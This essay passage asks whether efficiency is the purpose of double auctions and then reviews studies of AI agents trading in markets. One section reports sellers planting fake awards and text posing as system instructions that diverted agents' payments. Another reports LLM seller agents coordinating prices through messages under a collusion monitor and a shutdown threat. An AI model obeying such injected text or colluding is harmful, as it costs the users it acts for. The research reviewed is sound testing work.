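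Following a program doesn't make efficiency a goal. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012), Nagel denied that control by a program is enough to make a process goal-directed. His counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex, which lacks persistence.

Suppes also quotes an earlier warning from Nagel that a system's classification can change as people come to understand it. Before Newton, people regarded the fall of heavy bodies and the rise of smoke as goal-directed. The invisible hand may be a similar case, since Gode and Sunder's calculations explain, without reference to any aim, why buyers with high values tend to win. But such an explanation doesn't rule out a goal, since engineers understand exactly how a thermostat works and still say that it regulates the temperature. The auction is harder to call goal-directed because it doesn't measure the surplus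 the way a thermostat measures the temperature.

### Whether a market can be an agent

Another way to give the market an objective is to treat it as an agent in its own right. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents, including companies, trade unions, governments and universities. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) lists their three conditions. An agent must have:

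- representational states, such as beliefs;
- motivational states, such as desires or preferences;
- the capacity to process both and act on them.

A double auction arguably has a very simple representational state, the record of the best bid and the best ask, which it uses to make trades. But it doesn't represent surplus, which depends on values and costs that traders never submit. It's also hard to find a preference for efficiency in it. If we generously count the matching rule as a motivational state, the preference would be for trades, because the auction matches a bid with an ask whether the trade creates surplus or destroys it.

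A company that runs an exchange is a much better candidate. Its directors can come to believe that traders are missing good deals, decide that this matters and change a rule. Pettit (2023) adds further elements of group agency, including a voice that can speak for the group and a capacity for commitment. Unlike a matching rule, an exchange company can promise its customers not to raise fees for a year, and they can complain if it breaks that promise.

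The economist Alvin Roth makes a related distinction between markets and individual marketplaces. He compares markets with languages, which people create but feel they can't control. Marketplaces have proprietors and groups of users, so people can change the rules when something isn't working. An auction and its proprietor could together meet Nagel's test if the proprietor looks for lost surplus and changes the rules to recover it, which the auction doesn't do by itself.

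### What the designers had in mind

Simon used "artificial" to mean made by people, not fake. In his account, whether an artifact serves its purpose depends on the purpose, the artifact's structure and the environment. A sundial is useful in Phoenix, less so in Boston, and useless during an Arctic winter. A double auction also needs the right environment, including traders who avoid losses and don't all wait for someone else to make an offer.

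An artifact's purpose comes from the people who adapt it to their own goals, which is a problem for the fifth premise. A tree's shadow moves with the time of day as reliably as a sundial's, but only the sundial is for telling the time, because somebody made it for that.

In *Markets as Artifacts*, Sunder (2002) applied Simon's ideas to zero-intelligence traders. He argued that if markets are human artifacts, economists can study them without first building a complete science of individual behaviour. He borrowed Simon's comparison with bridges, which engineers can build safely without the right theory of elementary particles. The argument reasonably explains how economists can account for efficiency while ignoring many details about the traders, but it doesn't show that efficiency is the purpose of markets. That requires evidence about the people who made or kept the rules.

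The market in the 1993 experiment made the strongest case for efficiency without intention. Gode and Sunder, who designed the experiment, weren't aiming for efficiency with random traders either, since they took the result for a bug when they first saw it. They had borrowed the double auction from Smith, whose experiments tested economic theory.

Other markets have designers with clearer aims. The economists McAfee and Wilkie describe market design as choosing rules to achieve objectives such as efficiency, equity, revenue and broad participation. If designers choose a set of rules because it captures more surplus than the alternatives, efficiency is an engineered objective, meaning a result that people made, chose or kept the rules to bring about.

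### Exchanges that came before the theory

Traders were shouting bids and asks on exchanges long before Smith ran his first experiment in 1955. Nobody could have measured the efficiency of those markets, because the traders' values and costs were private.

A committee of brokers could still have wanted the best offers to come first, and willing buyers to find willing sellers, without having heard of allocative efficiency. Historians would need minutes, letters and records of rule changes to find out what the members intended. If members adopted price priority after complaints that high bidders were losing out, they were aiming at something close to efficiency. But if they wanted to stop arguments about who had traded first, their purpose was order on the trading floor, and any gain in efficiency was a side effect.

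Efficiency might instead explain why the practice survived. Simon says that surely no one designed the modern market economy, which grew from countless decisions over thousands of years. He recalls teaching architecture students who couldn't believe that medieval cities became so well patterned without a planner. Sunder suggests that double auctions "may have evolved" because they helped their users survive.

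It's a plausible suggestion, but Sunder gives no historical evidence for it, and Simon explains why plausibility isn't enough. We say that many Arctic animals are white because white fur is hard to see against snow. This becomes an explanation only when we add natural selection or some similar mechanism. For double auctions, a full explanation would have to establish four things:

1. Exchanges used different rules.
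2. Some of these rules captured more surplus than others.
3. Exchanges with the more efficient rules lasted longer or attracted more imitators, because of the extra surplus.
4. The rules stayed much the same as exchanges grew or copied one another.

The simulations support only the second. The third is the hardest to support, because an exchange can succeed for many reasons, including a legal monopoly, a good location or the number of traders who already use it.

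Even if traders can move freely between exchanges, they will care about the surplus they keep, not the total. Suppose one exchange captures a surplus of 15 and charges its members 4 in total, while a rival captures 13 and charges nothing. Traders keep 11 at the first exchange and 13 at the second, so they may choose the second even though it is less efficient.

The popularity of continuous auctions is also hard to explain by efficiency, since Sunder finds them less efficient than synchronised ones. If exchanges kept continuous trading because it discovers prices faster, then its purpose is speed. Simon cautions more generally that a rule may survive at a local maximum, where every small change would make it worse, even though a very different rule would do better.

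Philosophers disagree about what would follow if the evidence did show that double auctions spread because they were efficient. Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there, whether the thing is a tool that someone made or an organ that evolved. According to Suppes, Nagel objected to accounts that make natural selection resemble a choice by a conscious agent. On Wright's account, efficiency could be the function of a double auction, but only in the way that camouflage is the function of white fur. It would not give the rules or any person an aim.

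### Same rules, different histories

Imagine two exchanges with identical rules, including a fee of 0.10 per trade. The founder of the first chose the rules to capture as much surplus as possible and uses the fee to cover costs. The founder of the second chose them to earn fees. If both exchanges have the same ZI-C traders and the same random draws, every trade will be the same, and so will the efficiency.

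By the fifth premise, both sets of rules have efficiency and fee revenue as objectives, because they reliably produce both. The premise therefore gives us no way to distinguish between the two exchanges, although only one founder cares about surplus.

The difference between the founders appears when somebody proposes a change to the rules. Suppose a consultant finds a way to pair every buyer in the small market with the seller whose cost is 1 below the buyer's value. The number of trades rises from three to five and fee revenue from 0.30 to 0.50, but surplus falls from 15 to 5. The first founder rejects the proposal because it lowers surplus, while the second accepts it because it raises fee revenue. Records of rule changes would therefore be good evidence about the purpose of an old exchange's rules, because we can't infer that purpose from trades while the rules stay the same.

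Suppose a third exchange is created by accident. A programmer's mistake causes a message board to store the highest number from one group of users and the lowest from another, and to pair the two users whenever the numbers cross. People begin to trade through the board, and its rules happen to be the same as those of the other exchanges.

This exchange is just as efficient as the others. If they steer towards a state in which no bid meets an ask, so does this one, because steering depends only on how a system works now. But efficiency isn't yet its function by design or by survival, because nobody built it for efficiency and it hasn't outlasted less efficient rivals. If the programmer later notices that users are finding good deals and leaves the mistake in place for that reason, efficiency becomes an engineered objective without any change to the code.

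Some biologists would object to making function depend so heavily on history. Suppes describes a more neutral view, on which a part's biological role is whatever the organism uses it for. Gray jays, for example, use mucus to stick food to branches. On this view, the accidental exchange has the role of allocating goods from its first day. But an owner could use the same exchange to collect fees, so this sense of function doesn't single out efficiency as the objective.

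### Whose benefit surplus records

Economists can measure surplus in the laboratory because the experimenter assigns the values and costs. The students in Sunder's 1989 market traded what he calls an "unspecified good", which did not exist, so nobody had to make anything.

If the experimenter pays human subjects according to their results, these numbers still matter to the subjects. A buyer receives the assigned value of each unit, and a seller pays the assigned cost. When the small market captures its full surplus of 15, the subjects earn 15 between them. This is a real benefit to them, but it all comes from the research budget, so the experimenter would spend less if the market failed.

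When all the traders are programs, nobody receives the 15, and efficiency becomes a score. That score can mean very little, and this is clearest with ZI-U traders, whose bids don't depend on their values or costs. The experimenter could choose those values and costs after trading had finished. Choosing higher costs for the most expensive sellers could then turn a positive score into a negative one for the same trades.

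The efficiency score is easier to interpret with ZI-C traders, whose values and costs limit their orders. It measures how well the auction selects the buyers with the highest limits and the sellers with the lowest.

The efficiency of a market of programs can still help predict what the same rules would do for people, provided that each person's limit reflects what the good is worth to them. Engineers similarly learn about large systems by testing small models in wind tunnels, an example Simon mentions. A model aeroplane carries no passengers, but the forces on its wings help predict how a real one will fly. Simon accepts that a simulation is no better than its assumptions, but argues that it can still reveal consequences nobody had worked out.

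Simon thought the 1993 experiment showed that markets with very simple traders can clear, meaning that supply and demand roughly balance, but not that they reach an optimum. That conclusion is too cautious for the laboratory, where Gode and Sunder measured surplus directly and found that ZI-C traders captured nearly all of it. It's more convincing for ordinary markets, where an economist can see whether goods remain unsold but usually can't see what they were worth to the people who did or didn't buy them.

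Someone who knew those values still couldn't tell how much good a market does. Sunder treats efficiency as a measure of the market's contribution to social welfare, leaving aside how the gains are distributed. But a value in a double auction is the most someone can pay without loss, and that depends partly on wealth. A rich household might value a tank of water for its fountain at 10, while a poor household values the same tank for drinking at 6. If there is only one tank, 100% efficiency means that the water goes to the fountain, though an observer who measured thirst would call that allocation a failure.

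## What the result implies for markets of AI agents

Software agents can now search for goods, negotiate and pay on a person's behalf. Many of them run on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, draws a lesson for such agents from the 1993 experiment. If good rules can make a market of nearly random traders efficient, the rules matter even more when the traders are software whose aims and strategies may be opaque. (Aldridge has ties to a company that is developing one of the trading systems in the survey.)

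Although ZI-C traders choose prices at random, Gode and Sunder knew that each one would avoid losses and keep making offers. A market operator who can't see how AI agents decide doesn't know either of these things about them. In Brewer and Ratan's simulations, efficiency almost disappeared when most traders waited for others to make offers. Rules may well matter more when traders are opaque, but good rules aren't necessarily enough.

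The 1993 result also relied on conditions that the experimenters could guarantee. Each trader had a fixed private value or cost, never traded at a loss, and drew its bids independently of the others. Traders could not resell units, which were all identical. When agents trade for people, the operator can guarantee only some of these conditions.

### When the agent has to work out what a good is worth

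A ZI-C buyer's program includes a number for how much the good is worth to it, but a person who asks an agent to find dinner may have no such number in mind. Dinners also aren't interchangeable.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied this kind of purchase in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, either restaurants or contractors. Each restaurant customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. A meal that lacked any of these was worth nothing to the customer:

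Customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the meal meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set the value of a suitable meal at twice the average price of the dishes. If that average is $11, the value is $22, and a suitable meal for $10 gives the customer a gain of $12. The same meal without the required outdoor seating gives a loss of $10, which a limit on the price can't prevent because the price is already far below $22.

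A double auction ranks orders by price alone, so it needs a standard good. An operator can define a standard unit of electricity or of a particular grade of metal, but can't easily do so for a contractor's work.

Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with very simple methods of choosing a restaurant. One method picked at random among the restaurants that met all of the customer's requirements, making it roughly equivalent to a ZI-C trader. When agents had to find restaurants through an ordinary text search, the leading models beat the methods that ignored amenities but not the random method. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat it too and came close to the best possible result. Knowing which options were acceptable seems to have mattered more than skill in choosing among them.

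These scores leave out sellers' profits, so they don't measure allocative efficiency. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models also favoured the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at between 10 and 30 times.

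An agent's bias toward accepting the first proposal it receives hurts the customer only when a later proposal is better. A seller who habitually accepts the first bid has the same problem. An operator could offset this bias by holding proposals until a deadline and delivering them together.

Sellers may also try to change an agent's idea of what a good is worth. The researchers let one business add fake awards to its description, or text disguised as a system instruction to choose that business. The fake instructions often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. An operator can remove false descriptions, but it can't guarantee that every agent will have a fixed and accurate idea of what a good is worth.

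### Spending limits in payment systems

An operator or payment company can enforce a limit on what an agent spends. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google developed with more than 60 other organisations, does this with mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase without the user present works roughly as follows:

1. The shopping agent drafts mandates that limit what it may buy and pay.
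2. A trusted screen, which no language model may control, shows these limits to the user for approval.
3. The agent chooses a purchase and signs mandates for that exact transaction.
4. The merchant checks the purchase against the user's limits, and the company that supplies the payment credentials checks the payment.

Both checks have to run in deterministic code, which gives the same answer every time, so an agent can't talk its way past them.

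AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes two kinds of spending limit. An amount range caps each payment, while a budget caps total spending over several payments. In the specification's example, the cap on one payment is $200, and the agent spends $199.

A budget and a cap on each payment resemble the two constraints in the dispute between Gode and Sunder and their critics. A budget doesn't stop an agent from overpaying for a single unit. A cap on each payment works like the ZI-C limit if the user sets it at the right level. If the cap is too high, the user can still lose money. If it is too low, the agent misses good deals. For example, with a cap of $100 on something worth $150 to the user, the agent must reject every offer between those prices.

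AP2 therefore moves enforcement of the no-loss constraint from the trader's program into the payment system, but the user still has to set the right limit. The shopping agent drafts the mandate, and a busy user may approve whatever limit it suggests.

Misjudged limits could harm the whole market, as errors in the no-loss constraint did in Sunder and Tan's simulations. Their traders drew a new error with every order, though, whereas a user who sets the wrong limit repeats the same error. AP2's spending limits also apply only to buyers, so a seller's agent needs a separate minimum price to avoid selling below cost.

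### Resale

An operator can ban resale in its own market, as Gode and Sunder did, but it can't stop a buyer from selling the good somewhere else. The operator may not want a ban, since resale lets traders correct displacement. But resale can also encourage people to buy only because they expect the price to rise.

In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues looked for such speculation in a type of asset market where people often produce bubbles. When language models traded, prices typically stayed near the asset's fundamental value, which is the worth of its future payments. This is mildly reassuring about prices, but it gives little evidence about efficiency, which is hard to measure in those markets.

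### Independent bidding and learned collusion

ZI-C buyers draw their bids independently, so a low bid from one doesn't make the others more likely to bid low. Aldridge warns that AI agents may lack this independence if they learned from similar data or run the same model. Suppose ten sellers each have a one in ten chance of asking for far too much. If their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly ask a reasonable price. If all ten run the same model and always make the same mistakes, there is a one in ten chance that none will.

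Programs can also learn to respond to one another's behavior. Aldridge reports that Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward from each action and updates that estimate with experience. If one program cut its price, the others punished it.

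For example, two sellers might each earn 10 per period while prices are high. A seller that undercuts the other earns 15 once, then 4 in each of the next two periods while its rival retaliates. It earns 23 over the three periods instead of 30, so a program that learns from its profits may stop undercutting, even though nobody told it to collude.

Calvano and colleagues studied firms that set prices, not traders in a double auction. In 2025, Dou and colleagues studied the question in financial markets, as Aldridge reports. Their programs traded on private information and learned to react to it less than competitive traders would, which kept profits high. In some markets the threat of punishment sustained this behaviour. In others it came from learning biases that the programs shared, and this second kind of collusion persisted even when prices were efficient.

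Language models can discuss their plans. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, ran markets of five buyers and five sellers for 30 rounds. Every unit had a value of $100 and a cost of $80, and each agent could trade one unit per round. In some sessions the sellers could send each other messages. The researchers also tested a monitor that looked for collusion in the messages, and a note from the sellers' chief executive threatening to shut them down if their profit margins weren't healthy. The results below are for sellers running GPT-4.1:

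| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and a monitor | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, a monitor and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

With messages, sellers asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, and their written reasoning contained more signs of coordination. But their average profit was lower, and the ranges of uncertainty with and without messages overlapped for both price and profit.

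Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but with these values and costs any price between $80 and $100 is an equilibrium. At $96, for example, five buyers still want to buy and five sellers want to sell. Prices above $90 show that sellers kept more of the surplus, but they don't establish collusion. The sellers' reasoning and messages are stronger evidence of it.

Dividing total profit by the average margin gives a rough estimate of 80 trades without messages, 43 with them and 23 under pressure, out of a possible 150. Each trade created a $20 surplus, so sellers who held out for high prices apparently wasted much of the available surplus.

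Collusion can also be hard to detect in efficiency figures. In the small market with values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, suppose the sellers agree on a price of 7 and let only the two with the lowest costs sell. Surplus falls only from 15 to 14, so efficiency is still 93%. But the buyers' combined gain, which was 7.5 at a price of 5.50, falls to 4.

An operator can ban or monitor messages between traders, but it can't easily find out which model each agent runs, and it can't stop agents from learning from public prices.

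### Language models in Smith's auction

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat Vernon Smith's first test. Their market met several of the 1993 conditions. The good was standard, nobody could resell it, and each agent had a fixed private value or cost. They told agents in the prompt never to trade at a loss, but the market didn't block such trades.

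The values and costs matched those in Smith's test. In each of the five rounds, randomly chosen agents took up to 300 turns in total, and the market accepted only orders that improved on the best bid or ask. All the agents in a market ran the same model, and the researchers ran each market ten times.

| Model | Efficiency, first round | Efficiency, fifth round | Average of five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
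| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 53% |

Prices also varied more in every round than Smith's had. GPT-5.4 mini was the only model whose prices settled roughly as they do among human traders.

Struski and colleagues compared the models with Smith's human subjects, not with ZI-C traders. As a simple benchmark, expected efficiency with these values and costs would be 67% if each buyer met one seller at random and each pair traded whenever it could do so without a loss. GPT-5.4 averaged less than that, even though it traded in an auction.

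The main reason was that agents held out for better prices. When they improved the best bid or ask, it was mostly by only one cent, and GPT-5.4 agents usually refused to trade until the gap had almost closed. If a bid and an ask start $1 apart, closing the gap a cent at a time takes about 100 turns, so five trades would take about 500. A higher limit on turns might have produced more trades.

The result also complicates the evidence on collusion. Agrawal and colleagues counted one-cent price cuts in a stalled market as a possible signal between sellers. Struski and colleagues saw the same small cuts from agents that could not message each other, and suggest that the agents may have been reacting only to the latest displayed price.

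### The same models under different rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the agents, values and costs the same and changed only the rules. Four buyers had values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85, so the largest possible surplus was 120. He told agents not to bid above their value or ask below their cost. These were the average efficiencies, in per cent:

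| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised double auction | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Sellers post prices, buyers choose | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Buyers post prices, sellers choose | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Random pairs, one bid and one ask each | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

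The averages support Aldridge's view that rules matter with software traders, but the rules with the highest average don't suit every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the continuous auction than in the synchronised one, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 100% to 35%. An operator choosing rules therefore needs to know which models will trade, or test the rules with several of them.

The agents' caution explains much of the loss in random pairs. Expected efficiency under those rules would have been 84% if every buyer had bid their full value and every seller had asked their exact cost. The continuous auction was unusually strict because each agent acted only once per period. In LiCalzi and colleagues' simulations, ZI-C traders with only one order each captured about 50% of the surplus. The markets are too different for a direct comparison, but language models may well do better than random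 traders when there are few chances to trade.

Buyers received 83.7% of the surplus when sellers posted prices and 14.3% when buyers posted them. Whichever side posted prices tended to make generous offers, so an operator who chooses between these rules also chooses which side gains more.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compares free negotiation with formal procedures for matching participants according to their preferences, and concludes that good allocations require designed procedures. But under the more complex procedures, some agents misreported their preferences or didn't seem to understand the rules, which reduced efficiency.

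### Simple agents and capable ones

The 1993 result applies best to simple agents. An operator could give every user the same bidding program and ask only for a price limit. The program would keep making offers, stay within the limit and draw its bids independently. The remaining weakness would be the limits that users supply.

Users might abandon a simple trading program if a cleverer one earned them more. Wright and Wellman's results suggest that the gain from switching could be small if the simple program is well tuned, at least while few other users switch.

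*Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a market simulation with traders far more elaborate than zero-intelligence traders, and it calls Gode and Sunder's result an unresolved objection to its approach. It adds that zero-intelligence models reproduce efficiency but not some well-known patterns in financial prices, such as the tendency of volatile periods to cluster.

Unlike ZI-C traders, capable agents can plan for a later season, but they can also wait, hold out for more profit or coordinate. It isn't clear whether greater capability helps or harms efficiency overall. In Struski and colleagues' auction, GPT-5.4 mini produced a more efficient market than GPT-5.4, but in Chupilkin's experiment, the larger GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini under all five sets of rules. Neither study isolated the effect of a model's size, and the results may change with the next version of each model.

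### Who is responsible for the result

AP2's documentation raises the question of who is accountable if an agent makes a fraudulent or incorrect purchase. The candidates include the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment companies. The signed mandates and receipts help with disputes because they record what the user approved and what each party saw. If a payment exceeded the user's limit, for example, the company that should have checked the limit is an obvious one to examine first. But AP2 leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others.

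A market can perform poorly even when no transaction is faulty. Suppose every user tells an agent to maximise profit, every agent stays within its limit, and the exchange correctly matches every bid that meets an ask. The market can still lose half the surplus, as it nearly did with GPT-5.4. Since the loss comes from the combination of rules and traders, there may be no correct way to assign each party a percentage of the blame. It makes more sense to ask what each party decided, could have foreseen and could have changed.

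Users are responsible for the limits and instructions they give their agents. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, the chief executive's threat never mentioned collusion, but average prices were almost $6 higher with the threat than without it. A firm that gives its agent such an instruction bears much of the responsibility for what the agent then charges. But a single user has little influence over the whole market and can't see what other users have told their agents.

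The developer of a widely used model is better placed than its users to prevent errors that many agents share. A reluctance to move by more than one cent is a minor fault in one trader, but it can stall a market in which every trader has it. Users can't fix this one at a time, whereas the developer can test for it before release and change it in every copy. Struski and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues have both published their test markets, which makes it harder for a developer to claim that such problems were unforeseeable. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to agents' mistakes rather than to conflicts of interest between agents and users, which is another reason to hold developers responsible.

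Operators choose the rules and can see all the orders. They usually can't measure efficiency, so holding them to a particular percentage would be unreasonable. But they can see when orders are going unfilled, or when the first business to reply wins nearly every sale. They can also test their rules on the models that their customers use.

Some failures will surprise everyone the first time, and perhaps nobody is to blame for those. But if a market's operator learns that agents are ignoring better offers that arrive a second later, and keeps the rule that causes this because it collects a fee on every sale, it shares responsibility for the customers' losses from then on, even though it never intended them.
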